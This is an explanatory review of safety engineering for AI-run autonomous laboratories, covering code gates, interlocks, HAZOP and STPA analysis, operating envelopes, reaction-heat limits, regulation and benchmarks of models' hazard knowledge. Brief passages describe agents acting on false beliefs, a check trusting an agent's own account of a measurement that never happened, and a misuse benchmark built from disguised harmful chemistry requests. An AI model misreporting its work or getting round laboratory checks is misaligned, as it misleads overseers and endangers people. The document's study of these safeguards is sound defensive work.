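# Safe experimentation in AI-driven autonomous laboratories for the physical sciences

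## What an autonomous laboratory is and what can go wrong in one

An autonomous laboratory, also called a self-driving laboratory, is one in which software selects physical experiments, runs them on instruments and interprets the results to select the next ones. Materials scientists use them to make and test new solids, physicists to calibrate delicate instruments, and chemists to search for catalysts. NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (2026) describes one that works through hundreds of recipes and reaction conditions. A robot that processes a fixed list of samples overnight is not an autonomous laboratory. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes autonomous laboratories from such automation by the closed feedback loop between selecting experiments and interpreting them.

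Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, list three components of an autonomous laboratory: automated instruments, AI that designs the experiments, and orchestration software that schedules the work and manages the data. Some laboratories fit everything into one compact unit. Others spread the instruments over separate stations, and a robot carries samples from one to the next. In both designs the software controls heat, voltage and the handling of glassware and chemicals, so its errors have physical consequences.

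### One experiment round the loop

A laser calibration at Duke University is a convenient example because its designers documented every layer. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code...* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model ran experiments on an apparatus that holds two charged particles in a vacuum and probes them with lasers. One early task was to find the exact laser frequency that excites a particular transition in a calcium ion.

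The planner is the software that decides what to do next. Here it was an agent, a language model that acts through software tools over many steps. A researcher gave it the goal in one sentence, with some facts about the laser and the magnetic field. The agent chose to begin with a coarse scan using strong, short pulses, and wrote a Python script to run it. The script went first to a gate, a program that every command must pass before it reaches the instrument. This gate ran the script in a simulation and checked each operation against limits that the researchers had set for each device. A small server then passed the script to the laboratory's ordinary control program, and dedicated electronics executed it as precisely timed laser pulses. A detector measured the light from the ion and the data went back to the agent, which then ran a narrow scan with weak pulses to resolve the line. It fitted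 the result and stored the frequency where all its later experiments would read it, so an error in that value would have affected all of them.

The control stack is everything between the agent's request and the laser pulse: the gate, the server, the control program and the timing electronics. Many instruments also have firmware, a program built in by the manufacturer. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes a chemistry bench where the hotplate's firmware stores a maximum temperature setting. An interlock is a device or low-level program that blocks a dangerous action regardless of where the request comes from. It belongs near the bottom of the stack, where a mistake higher up cannot bypass it. Laboratories differ in how tightly they couple the layers. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*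 (2026) describes a system in which the agent and the control program communicate only through files, so either can crash and restart during a campaign without losing information.

### Planners that search and planners that write

For much of the field's history, the planner was an optimiser. Lee and colleagues call Bayesian optimisation the most widely adopted method. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses the model to predict the outcome of untried settings, and picks the next setting with a scoring rule that usually balances promising predictions against uncertain ones. It cannot change the procedure. As Wang and colleagues point out, researchers design and code every step, and the algorithm searches only the settings.

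They present the fixed procedure as a limitation, and it does limit the science, but it also makes safety easier to check. A person can read the procedure once, confirm that the door opens before the robot arm goes in, and work out which temperatures or speeds are too high. The optimiser cannot skip the step that opens the door, although it may still choose a bad combination of settings.

An agent that writes its own procedures or code can reorder steps or call a device in a way that nobody foresaw. It writes each procedure shortly before running it, and the next one is different, so a single review in advance no longer covers the laboratory's behaviour and each command has to be checked. Reading the code is not enough either. Wang and colleagues note that a general-purpose programming language always offers another way to express a forbidden operation, in a form that a checker does not recognise.

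How much an agent can write depends more on the interface people build for it than on the model. The physics system with the file exchange lets its agent design experiments but accepts only a complete set of values, each within an allowed range. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that wrote whole recipes in a coating machine's native language, and reports sixteen failure modes in the interface between the two. The agent in *Self-Building Labs* (2026) goes further and develops new physical skills for a robot, by trial in simulation and then on the real machine. These skills include operating a chemical analyser designed for human hands.

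Autonomous laboratories have developed over about 35 years. By King's account, Jan Żytkow and colleagues first let an AI system control laboratory equipment directly in 1990. King's own Robot Scientist project then built Adam, which formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to distinguish between them and ran those experiments with robots. His group published on Adam in 2004 and 2009. Its successor Eve, from 2015, screened drug compounds and put more emphasis on efficient search. King regards Eve, his own machine, as the ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories. In 2023 Coscientist connected language models to code execution and automated chemistry, and the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported making dozens of inorganic compounds on its own. By 2026 the press was covering autonomous laboratories as working facilities. *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run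 lab experiments* (Riddle, 2026) describes the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, where robots have replaced the benches. *AI-Powered Robotic Laboratory Paves the Way for Discovering Next-Generation Heat-Resistant Coatings* (AZoRobotics, 2026) describes a laboratory that automates the work from weighing powders to emptying the furnace.

### Well-formed commands and safe commands

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework, uses the term "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" for the difference between a command that a computer accepts and one that is safe to carry out. Wattoo and colleagues give a small example. On a cheap replica of their laboratory, a collaborator changed one height coordinate in a script from 0.10 to 0.08. Both values are valid, but at 0.08 the robot arm drove the glass vial it was holding into the ground and broke it.

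Limits inside each device catch only some of these errors. Wattoo and colleagues explain that a robot arm's firmware may reject coordinates below the floor but still allow a collision with a neighbouring arm, because it covers only its own device. Safety also depends on the state of the room. The same command, "Move into the dosing device", is harmless when the door is open but destructive when it is shut.

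Sometimes an experiment depends on a state that no instrument measures. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents prepare the tip of a microscope that images surfaces atom by atom. Image quality depends on how the last few atoms of the tip are arranged, which the operator can only infer from the images. One agent applied the same 5-volt, one-millisecond pulse twice. The first pulse left the tip with several competing points, and the second sharpened it. A gate can keep such a pulse within a permitted voltage, but it cannot predict which of these results will follow.

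A command can also be physically safe but scientifically useless. Wang and colleagues say that their gate checks only hardware limits, so a script can satisfy every limit and still run a meaningless sequence. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on liquid-dispensing robots, describes protocol errors of this kind that pass every syntax check.

### Why a factory is easier to protect

Research laboratories change more often than factories, which repeat one process on a line that engineers have already debugged. Wattoo and colleagues describe these laboratories as "perennially in prototyping mode", with people moving equipment, swapping tools and editing scripts. Some of these people are students with no hardware experience. Each change can invalidate a check that was correct the day before. One answer is to make the robot wait for a person. The chemistry platform in *La Agente Óptima* (2026) will not start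 a campaign until a technician has completed the set-up, and it rejects a robot that has no vials.

Much of the equipment in autonomous laboratories was not designed for robots. Ferreira da Silva, Moore and colleagues (2024) report in *Shaping the Future of Self-Driving Autonomous Laboratories Workshop* that instruments with no support for networking or automation are a persistent problem. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that the A-Lab team once had to rig a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could start it. Improvised connections like this work, but they don't come with a manufacturer's safety limits.

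The materials pose a harder safety problem than the equipment. A compound that has never been made has no safety data, and an experiment may be meant to find the temperature at which a new mixture becomes unstable. Software can check limits based on known hazards, but these cover only part of the danger. In an ordinary laboratory, people handle the rest. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of a trained chemist who recognises the signs of a runaway reaction and steps in.

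At night there may be no such person. Sisson describes the A-Lab after midnight, with powders mixing, furnaces running and nobody in the room. When a rack jams or a sample spills, the work halts, and a sleeping graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack message and tries to fix the problem from bed using the laboratory's cameras. This works only if the system notices the fault and somebody can fix it remotely. *PREVENT* (2025), a study of mobile robots in chemistry, points out that the usual laser-ranging and force sensors do not detect a small spill, a stray vial or a contaminated glove. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026), an operator controlling a robot arm remotely cleaned up a simulated chemical spill, but avoiding collisions during resets still depended on a clear workspace and the operator's attention.

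### Four kinds of harm

Existing severity scales mostly cover equipment and workflow failures. *LabRobFail* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory-robot failures, defines "fatal" failures as equipment damage that needs manual intervention, and it has no class for an experiment that runs smoothly but gives a wrong answer. A fuller classification has four kinds of accident: injury, instrument damage, lost samples or time, and false results that mislead later experiments. Deliberate misuse is a security problem and needs different defences.

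**Injury.** Documented injuries in autonomous laboratories are hard to find, but people who work with the machines warn that they can happen. Science Jubilee's *Tool Crash Detection*, a manual page for an open-source laboratory robot, tells users "You will (almost certainly) crash your Jubilee" and lists the possible consequences, which include a restart, thousands of dollars of damage, spilled chemicals and crush injuries. The page does not report that anyone has been hurt.

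**Instrument damage.** The dosing device in Wattoo and colleagues' laboratory has a glass door that software opens and closes. The door has broken because human programmers forgot the line `open_door()`. Wattoo and colleagues mention "instances" of this but give no count or cost. An agent that writes the same kind of script can omit the same line, and the equipment would run its script in the same way.

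**Lost samples or time** are probably the most common harm, and the least dramatic. In *Accelerating Laboratory Automation Through Robot Skill Learning For Sample Scraping* (2022), a robot scraping powder from vials pushed one over and could not detect the failure. The researchers then kept the vials in racks and made the arm retreat when the force grew too large. One of the microscope agents in Cheng and colleagues' study spent 222 minutes looking for a clean patch of surface, found none and stopped. A researcher turned the sample holder by hand, an adjustment that no software controls, and the agent then finished in 29 minutes. A larger loss is possible at Duke, where switching off the trap's radio-frequency field would release every ion and force a full reload, so the agent needs a person's approval to do it.

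**False results.** The best-known case is the A-Lab's. Chemistry World reported the original claim that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, in 17 days of independent operation. Outside researchers soon questioned it. In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues removed one compound because the training data had included it by mistake. They re-analysed the X-ray patterns for the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The software's interpretations mostly held up, but it had counted four results as successes on inconclusive evidence. Each result in the laboratory feeds the next experiment, and the correction does not trace whether those four influenced later choices.

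Cheng and colleagues observed an agent acting on a false belief during an experiment. The motor that moves their microscope's tip had jammed, and nobody had told the agent. It inferred that the tip had moved off the crystal onto the surrounding glue, so it commanded longer moves. After the operator explained the jam and raised the motor's voltage, the agent ordered another 6,000 steps, and the tip moved about 6.5 nanometres. The final image passed an expert's check, so the error wasted time but did not corrupt the result. *APEXA* (2026) describes a worse possibility at a synchrotron, a facility that produces intense X-rays. The connection between the agent and its tools can silently drop a request, and a check that relied on the agent's own account would pass a measurement that never took place.

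### How thin the public record is

The documented incidents are a handful of breakages, stoppages, misreadings and corrections. Nearly all come from research groups that chose to report their own failures, and several involve human programming errors or faults that would also have caused problems for a human operator. In one test, Cheng and colleagues deliberately bent an imaging tip without telling the agent, which never identified the problem. The expert who took over could not get a good image with that tip either.

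The more alarming scenarios are warnings rather than reports of events in autonomous laboratories. *Chemist Eye* (2025) warns that robots might keep working through a fire until somebody shuts them down by hand. *PREVENT* mentions deaths from chemical hazards but does not attribute them to an autonomous laboratory. *Safe-SDL* illustrates its gap with a conceptual picture of thermal runaway, collisions and toxic release. The perspective *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (Leong and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Reviews Chemistry* in 2025) describes potential accidents "from near-misses to catastrophic failures". These are sensible things to design against, since ordinary laboratories have fires and spills, but they are not evidence of how often such accidents happen in autonomous laboratories.

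The lack of reported injuries also does not show that the laboratories are safe. A policy review, *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, calls for an assessment of the risks before the technology spreads further. To calculate how often incidents occur, such an assessment would need the data that *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* recommends every study publish: the error rate of each step, how the system failed, and whether it recovered. Without these data, nobody outside the Hein Lab can tell whether its glass door broke once in a hundred runs or once in ten thousand.

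## Turning hazards into limits that software can check

Without published failure rates, anyone building an autonomous laboratory has to work out in advance what could go wrong. They can list the hazards using methods that engineers developed mostly for chemical plants, aircraft and weapons. Each hazard then becomes a limit that a program can check before a command runs. Together, the limits form the operating envelope, the stated conditions within which the system may act without human approval.

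In a robot that doses a reagent, for example, an arm carries a needle to a flask, and a pump pushes reagent through the needle at a rate the planner sets. The flask stands in a cooling bath on a magnetic stirrer, which spins a small bar inside the liquid. The reagent reacts with the flask's contents and gives off heat.

### Finding the hazards

Published hazard lists save some time at the start. *PREVENT* lists spills, broken glassware, dropped vials, missing objects and racks with a misplaced vial. It also includes the lithium-ion batteries in mobile robots, which can explode in a fire and which a chemist might overlook. A general list cannot cover every hazard at a particular bench, so the people who know the bench have to go through it systematically.

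A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a structured team exercise that dates from the 1960s. The international guide to it is IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). Borrelli (2015), in *HAZOP*, gives the procedure in a short form. The team picks a component, notes what it is supposed to do, and combines a parameter such as flow with a guide word such as "more", "none" or "other than". Each combination describes a deviation. The team then looks for its causes and consequences, and decides whether the existing protection is good enough. For the dosing robot, part of the worksheet might look like this:

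| Parameter and guide word | Consequence | Possible cause | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, more | Heat builds up faster than the bath can remove it | Wrong syringe size in the pump settings | Maximum dosing rate |
| Flow, none | The planner gets a result for a reaction that never happened | Blocked needle or empty bottle | The flask must gain the expected weight |
| Flow, other than | The wrong reagent enters the flask | Somebody swapped two bottles | The barcode must match the request |
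| Agitation, none | Reagent collects in one place and reacts all at once when stirring resumes | The stirrer bar has slipped | No dosing unless a sensor shows the bar turning |
| Temperature, less | The reaction slows and unreacted reagent builds up | The bath is too cold | Minimum temperature for dosing |
| Time, step skipped | Reagent runs onto the bench | No flask in the holder | No dosing unless a sensor detects a flask |

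A flask that is too cold accumulates unreacted reagent that will react later. People are most likely to miss the low-temperature row because cooling seems safe.

Failure modes and effects analysis instead goes through the equipment part by part. For the pump, the team would list a leaking seal, a stalled motor and a valve that sticks open, and trace how each affects the flask. Many versions also score each failure for severity, likelihood and ease of detection, and multiply the scores to rank the failures. In an autonomous laboratory, the likelihood score would be mostly guesswork. The method also suits seals and valves better than it does planners. Leveson and Thomas (2018) point out in *STPA Handbook* that such methods assume failures happen at random with some probability, which is not how software and people behave.

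System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from commands and allows for accidents in which every part works as specified. One example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose leg sensors were meant to detect touchdown. The sensors normally gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a medical robot, lists timing mismatches and wrong assumptions between components among the causes the method can find. An agent that writes its own procedures could easily produce both.

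The analysis begins with the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. The team then draws the control structure: who sends commands to what, and what information comes back. Next it takes each command and looks for the conditions in which it would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways this can happen. For the dosing robot, they could be:

- **A missing command:** the controller does not stop the pump when the flask approaches its temperature limit.
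- **A command in the wrong conditions:** the controller starts the pump while the stirrer bar is still.
- **A command at the wrong time:** the controller starts the pump before the bath has reached its working temperature.
- **A command of the wrong duration:** the controller keeps the pump running after the flask has received its full dose.

Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* analyzes a system similar to this robot, a reactor with one valve for a toxic catalyst and another for cooling water. One unsafe command is "Computer opens catalyst valve when water valve not open". Thomas negates this to get a constraint, that the computer must not open the catalyst valve unless the water valve is open. In the same way, the second item above becomes "do not start the pump unless the bar is turning", which can be translated almost directly into code.

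The last step is to ask how the unsafe command could come about. Suppose the agent orders stirring, the hotplate acknowledges the order, and the agent records the stirrer as on. The motor is turning, but the bar has slipped off its magnetic drive and stopped. A check that reads the command log, or even the motor speed, would let the dosing go ahead. Enforcing the constraint therefore requires a camera or some other sensor that observes the bar itself. Leveson and Thomas also advise writing down an unsafe command even if a safeguard against it already exists, because the safeguard may fail.

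STPA's developers report that in every comparison so far it found all the causes that older methods found, and more. Thomas cites a blood-gas analyser for which an existing failure-modes analysis had found 75 accident causes, while a master's student using STPA found 175. He also cites a blind study of power-plant equipment in which only STPA found the scenario behind a real accident. These are the developers' own summaries, and a longer list of causes does not by itself prevent more accidents. The handbook also acknowledges that the control diagram does not usually capture physical proximity or the spread of a fire, which matter on a crowded bench.

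A small laboratory can sensibly use HAZOP for the chemistry and STPA for anything that software commands, and reserve failure-modes analysis for the few parts on which everything else depends, such as a relief valve or a temperature sensor. Whoever moves an instrument or changes a tool should redo the rows of the analysis that the change affects.

### From a list to an envelope

*Safe-SDL* borrows the idea of an operating envelope from self-driving cars and gives it a mathematical form. Let x be the state of the laboratory: temperatures, pressures, positions, the contents of each vessel and the step the procedure has reached. Each limit becomes a function cᵢ(x) that is zero or negative when the state is acceptable. The envelope is then the set of states for which

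cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i from 1 to m,

where m is the number of limits. One positive value is enough to put the laboratory outside. The dosing robot needs several types of limit, with numbers here chosen for illustration:

| Type of limit | Example | c(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Device range | The bath may not exceed 60 °C | bath temperature − 60 |
| Combined limit across devices | Two pumps may each deliver 50 mL, but the flask holds 20 mL already and must stay below 80 mL | 20 + volume A + volume B − 80 |
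| Chemical compatibility | Only pairs on an approved list may meet | 0 if the pair is on the list, otherwise 1 |
| Order of steps | Stirring comes before dosing | 1 if the pump runs while the bar is still, otherwise 0 |
| Exclusion zone | The needle stays 150 mm from the neighbouring arm | 150 − distance in mm |

The combined limit is needed because checking each device's range is not enough. Each pump could deliver its permitted 50 mL, and together they would exceed the flask's limit by 40 mL without either reporting an error. The compatibility rule is deliberately strict and gives a pair that nobody has assessed a score of 1, the same as a pair known to be dangerous. Most of the rules in RABIT, the checking tool from the chemistry bench with the glass door, govern the order of steps.

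*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Google that checks an agent's commands against a model of a liquid-handling robot. In one case, the agent tried to lower eight pipetting channels into a trough at once. The software calculated that eight tips span at least 72.0 mm, 0.8 mm more than the trough's length of 71.2 mm, and refused the move. The agent then switched to seven channels, which span 63.0 mm. The system also checks volumes and chemical compatibility, but its three case studies used only dye and water, so they do not show how well it would catch a dangerous mixture.

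*Safe-SDL* gives further examples for chemistry. Pressure stays below 80% of the vessel's rated burst pressure, the vapour in the air stays below the legal exposure limit, and the total chemical energy stored in the building stays below a fixed ceiling. For high-temperature work under inert gas, oxygen stays below 50 parts per million. Manufacturers usually state a maximum working pressure well below the burst pressure, and where they do, that lower number should be the pressure limit instead.

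To check a constraint, software needs both the fixed limits and the current state. *UniLabOS* (2025), an operating system for autonomous laboratories, stores these in separate fields of each object's record. One holds fixed properties, such as a vessel's maximum volume and the materials it tolerates, and another holds changing values, such as its current volume and temperature. The safe choice is to count a missing or old reading as a violation, because otherwise a vessel with a disconnected thermometer could exceed its temperature limit undetected.

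Some limits belong in an interlock rather than in software. King argues that even the most capable planner should be physically unable to override an interlock. The dosing robot, for example, could have a thermal cut-out wired directly into the heater's power supply and set slightly above the software limit. *UniLabOS* keeps interlocks on computers inside the laboratory so that they still work if the cloud connection fails. Combined limits and compatibility rules are harder to build into hardware because no single device has all the information, so the software check may be the only one.

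### How much reagent may wait in the flask

A temperature limit acts too late on a reaction that releases a lot of heat. A flask at 25 °C satisfies the limit even if it holds enough unreacted reagent to boil the solvent a minute later. *Safe-SDL* therefore distinguishes states that are acceptable now from those that also let the laboratory remain in an acceptable state. For the dosing robot, this means limiting the amount of unreacted reagent as well as the temperature.

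The limit comes from the adiabatic temperature rise, which is how much the mixture would warm up if all the reagent reacted and no heat escaped:

temperature rise = heat of reaction × concentration ÷ volumetric heat capacity

Suppose the reaction releases 100 kJ per mole and a litre of the mixture needs 1.8 kJ to warm by one kelvin. If the planner requests a single addition, or bolus, that would bring the reagent to 2 mol/L, the calculated temperature rise is 100 × 2 ÷ 1.8, or about 111 K. Starting from 25 °C, that rise would take the mixture to 136 °C, but the solvent boils at 66 °C, so the mixture would boil violently long before reaching that temperature.

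With a safety margin of 10 K, the mixture may reach at most 56 °C, which allows a rise of 31 K. Turning the formula round gives the largest safe concentration of unreacted reagent: 31 × 1.8 ÷ 100, or about 0.56 mol/L. As a constraint for the envelope, with T for the current temperature in °C and C for the unreacted concentration in mol/L, it reads

c(x) = T + (100 × C ÷ 1.8) − 56 ≤ 0.

For the bolus, c is 25 + 111 − 56, or +80, so the gate rejects it. The largest safe concentration also falls as the flask gets warmer. At 40 °C, only 16 K of headroom remains, and the limit drops to about 0.29 mol/L. A fixed maximum dose in the pump's settings would not account for this.

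The same total amount can be added safely if it reacts as it is added, and the simplest way to do this is in portions. Four additions of 0.5 mol/L would each raise the temperature by at most 28 K, to 53 °C. Before adding each new portion, the robot waits until the flask has cooled to 25 °C and a measurement shows that the previous portion has reacted. If the first portion produces no heat, the robot should stop and call someone, because some reactions start only after a delay, and adding more before then can let a large amount of unreacted material build up.

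Continuous dosing needs two more checks. First, the cooling must remove heat as fast as the reaction releases it. In a one-litre batch, adding the 2 moles over 30 minutes releases 200 kJ, an average of 111 watts. Second, the reaction must consume the reagent fast enough to keep the unreacted amount within the limit. If the reagent disappears at a rate proportional to how much is present, with a time constant of 8 minutes (after 8 minutes, about 37% of any portion is left), dosing over 30 minutes leaves no more than about 0.53 mol/L unreacted, which is just inside the limit. With a time constant of 20 minutes, the unreacted reagent climbs to about 1.04 mol/L, which could take the flask to 83 °C if the cooling failed. That reaction would need at least about 70 minutes of dosing, so an instruction to add the reagent slowly becomes a usable limit only once the minimum dosing time has been calculated.

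The calculation leaves out the change in volume as reagent is added and any gas the reaction gives off. More seriously, it covers only the intended reaction. If the product begins to decompose at 50 °C and releases heat as it does, the ceiling has to be below 50 °C, regardless of the boiling point.

Fast physical processes need the same approach. *Safe-SDL* mentions flash Joule heating, which makes materials with a burst of electric current and can exceed 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. No software check can react in that time, so the limit has to apply to the energy stored before the pulse. The energy in a capacitor is half its capacitance times the square of its voltage. A 60-millifarad bank with a 1 kJ ceiling can therefore be charged to at most about 183 volts. A charger that cannot supply more than that enforces the limit without software.

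### When nobody knows the heat of reaction

An autonomous laboratory often looks for reactions that nobody has run before, so it may not have a figure like 100 kJ/mol to work with. *Safe-SDL* recommends making conservative assumptions about heat release until experiments allow a better model. It gives no procedure for doing this, but the formula suggests one.

An unknown value should fail the check. The planner should not be able to substitute its own estimate, because a language model can produce a plausible number for any reaction and the gate cannot distinguish it from a measured one. A chemist can instead set an upper bound from similar reactions for the software to use. If the bound is 300 kJ/mol, the largest safe concentration in the example drops from 0.56 to about 0.19 mol/L, and diluting the reaction to that level is the easiest protection available.

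Working on a smaller scale reduces the total heat released. At 2 mol/L, a millilitre releases 0.2 kJ and a litre releases 200 kJ. The millilitre also loses heat faster through its relatively larger surface, and a shield can contain it. If no heat escapes, though, both get equally hot, because the formula does not include volume. The usual next step is to measure the heat in a reaction calorimeter as the reagent goes in, and to heat a few milligrams of the mixture in a scanning calorimeter to find out whether it decomposes and at what temperature. The measured value then replaces the bound, but only for that reaction. If the planner changes the solvent, the catalyst or a group on the molecule, the value becomes an estimate again. Where the limit itself can be found only by experiment, the planner has to approach it cautiously, which is a separate problem.

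### How far to trust Safe-SDL

*Safe-SDL* is the most complete published attempt to combine these pieces in one design. Besides the envelope, it proposes control barrier functions, which adjust commands in real time to keep the system within its limits, and a transaction protocol that simulates and tests each command before running it. It also makes scientists responsible for the plans, safety engineers for the limits, and integrators and manufacturers for the hardware. It is a useful checklist for builders, and the example constraints in its appendix are specific enough to adapt.

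The evidence for the framework is much weaker than its wording suggests. Its validation chapter cites benchmarks in which language models fail to recognise laboratory hazards. Those results support having external checks, but they don't show that the framework's checks work. The chapter also explains how engineers could formally verify the critical software, but it doesn't present a verified version. It defines measures such as incident rate and the share of safe operations wrongly flagged, but reports no values for them. A note at the end defers empirical deployment results to future versions.

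*Safe-SDL*'s main example is a "documented intervention" in which the framework supposedly prevented a thermal runaway. A planner orders all of a catalyst to be added at once. A digital twin, a simulation kept in step with the real laboratory, predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, so the software rejects the command. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the reaction runs safely. The chemistry is plausible and resembles the calculation above, but *Safe-SDL* does not name the reagents, reactor, date or place, and it reproduces no log.

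The text attributes the underlying system to *UniLabOS*, whose paper reports no such event. The paper's four demonstrations are a liquid-handling workstation, an organic synthesis, a battery-electrolyte facility and a water electrolyser. The synthesis included a Grignard addition, which releases a lot of heat, and it yielded 5.3 grams of product, but the paper doesn't mention a rejected command. The simulations in *UniLabOS* check for collisions, unreachable positions and wrong liquid volumes, not for heat of reaction. Both papers call the transaction protocol CRUTD, but the letters stand for create, read, update, transfer and delete in *UniLabOS* and for create, read, undergo, test and do in *Safe-SDL*.

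The two groups share several institutions, so the example may be based on an unpublished incident, but without a published record it is best treated as an illustration. The same applies to the framework's list of incidents from "documented" deployments, which includes overheating caused by AI-recommended conditions but identifies no individual case. Another account is better supported, because *Safe-SDL* cites two earlier publications for it. A synthesis produced a by-product with the same mass as the target, the mass spectrometer could not tell them apart, and the system carried on with the wrong material. The remedy was a second kind of measurement.

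Several layers of checks may also not make an accident unlikely, because they can share inputs and fail together. *Safe-SDL* describes its layers as independent, but if the heat of reaction in the database is ten times too low, the envelope check and the simulation both pass the bolus because both use that number. The control barrier function reads the real temperature, but by the time the temperature rises, the reagent is already in the flask and the cooling may be too weak. Protection against a wrong number has to come from something that does not use it, such as a syringe too small to hold a dangerous dose.

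### What the law requires before the machine runs

Laboratory chemical-safety law makes the employer responsible, whether a person or an AI system designs the experiment. In the European Union, the Chemical Agents Directive requires employers to assess the risks of hazardous chemicals and put protective measures in place before a new activity begins. In the United States, the federal Laboratory Standard requires staff training, compliance with exposure limits and a written chemical hygiene plan that states which operations need advance approval. It also requires employers to assume that any by-product of unknown composition made in the laboratory is hazardous.

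These rules fit an autonomous laboratory well despite their age. The operating envelope should be no wider than what the risk assessment covers. If the planner selects a reagent outside the assessment, using it is arguably a new activity, and the software should hold the request until a person has assessed it. *Safe-SDL* suggests encoding legal limits, such as the quantities of chemicals that a fire code allows in a building. This works for quantities and concentrations, but training and a safety officer's judgement cannot be expressed as inequalities.

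The main standard for the robot itself is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Its first part is for robot manufacturers and its second is for integrators, who build robots into working cells. An integrator has to assess the whole application, including the tool and the object it carries, so the same arm needs a different assessment when it holds a vial of acid. The new edition is more explicit about how reliable safety functions such as a protective stop must be. It also includes earlier guidance on people and robots sharing a space, and adds cybersecurity where an attack could affect safety. The standard is voluntary in itself, and it covers industrial robots but gives no guidance on the chemistry.

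The EU Machinery Regulation, which is binding, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Some older guides give 14 January, which the EU later corrected, as a table from IBF Solutions shows. The Regulation also covers people who build a machine for their own use, so a university group that assembles a robot cell can have a manufacturer's duties. It exempts machinery specially designed for research and meant for temporary use in a laboratory. Under the European Commission's guide to the old directive, the same exemption did not cover permanent equipment for general research, so a laboratory that expects to run for years should not count on it.

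The Regulation sets specific requirements for safety functions that rely on machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour. An outside body must assess these functions before the machine goes into service. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, record data on its safety-related decisions and store it for a year, and allow people to correct the machine at any time. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" includes a model that learned from data but no longer changes once installed.

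According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them. A British government memorandum, included in the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), states that AI in a machine counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component and the machine belongs to a category that requires outside assessment. According to the memorandum, few machines are likely to qualify at present.

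On this test, a camera system that uses machine learning to detect people and stop the arm is a safety component. An optimiser that chooses the next recipe would seem not to be one, because the test excludes software that only improves performance. But the memorandum's definition also includes AI whose malfunction could endanger people, so a planner that directly controls a heater and a pump might qualify. A laboratory can argue more strongly that its planner is not a safety component if independent interlocks limit what a malfunction can do.

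## Testing the AI's knowledge and conduct before it is given instruments

Limits and interlocks restrict what a planner can do, but the builder also needs to know how often the planner will run into them and how it behaves within them. An optimiser needs little such testing, because it only proposes settings within a fixed procedure. An agent needs three kinds of test, because a good result on one is weak evidence about the others. Written questions show whether the model recognises a hazard. Simulated tasks show whether a robot can finish laboratory work without spilling or breaking anything. Supervised tasks on a real instrument show whether the agent follows its instructions when its commands move hardware.

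### Questions about hazards

LabSafety Bench is a written test with 765 multiple-choice questions based on US workplace-safety rules. It also has 404 laboratory scenarios with 3,128 open-ended questions, in which the model has to identify the hazards of an experiment or predict the consequences of a mistake. Its developers tested 19 models, including GPT-4o, and none scored above 70% at identifying hazards. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date.

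Tests published in 2026 use newer models and add pictures of the bench. For *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a robot with cameras on its head, torso and wrists photographed a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. The test has 164 tasks. Models answer multiple-choice questions about each scene, then list the hazards in their own words and write a plan. For the most dangerous tasks, the correct plan is to refuse.

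GPT-5.2 scored 76.4% on the multiple-choice questions, but its open-ended safety score was only 53.7%. People scored 92.0% and 87.3%. Half of GPT-5.2's plans passed, compared with 85.4% of the human ones. Multiple choice probably overstates the models' ability because the options already include the hazard, whereas an agent in a laboratory has to notice it without that hint. One reservation is that GPT-5.2 also helped generate the tasks.

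*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's judgement during an experiment. Its 756 questions, most of them about organic synthesis, come from real laboratory records. The model sees a photograph, spectrum or instrument screen with some context, and has to explain what is happening or choose the next step. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 45.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 43.6%. The models did worst on questions about the work that follows a reaction, where the right answer often depends on earlier steps. The most common errors were misreading the evidence and making decisions that conflicted with it.

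People also scored low on this test. On a subset of 100 questions, five PhD-level participants averaged 45.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7%, and five undergraduates averaged 31.0%. The test is evidently very hard, and a score below 50% doesn't by itself make someone unfit to work in a laboratory. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released stronger models than the ones tested.

### Refusing a dangerous request

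Other tests measure resistance to misuse. *SOSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,000 harmful requests, 500 each in chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. The researchers started with substances and concepts that regulations class as hazardous, such as highly unstable explosives, and added technical synonyms that take expertise to recognise. A language model then wrote variations on the requests, and the researchers kept only those that at least one of three small, weakly protected models answered harmfully.

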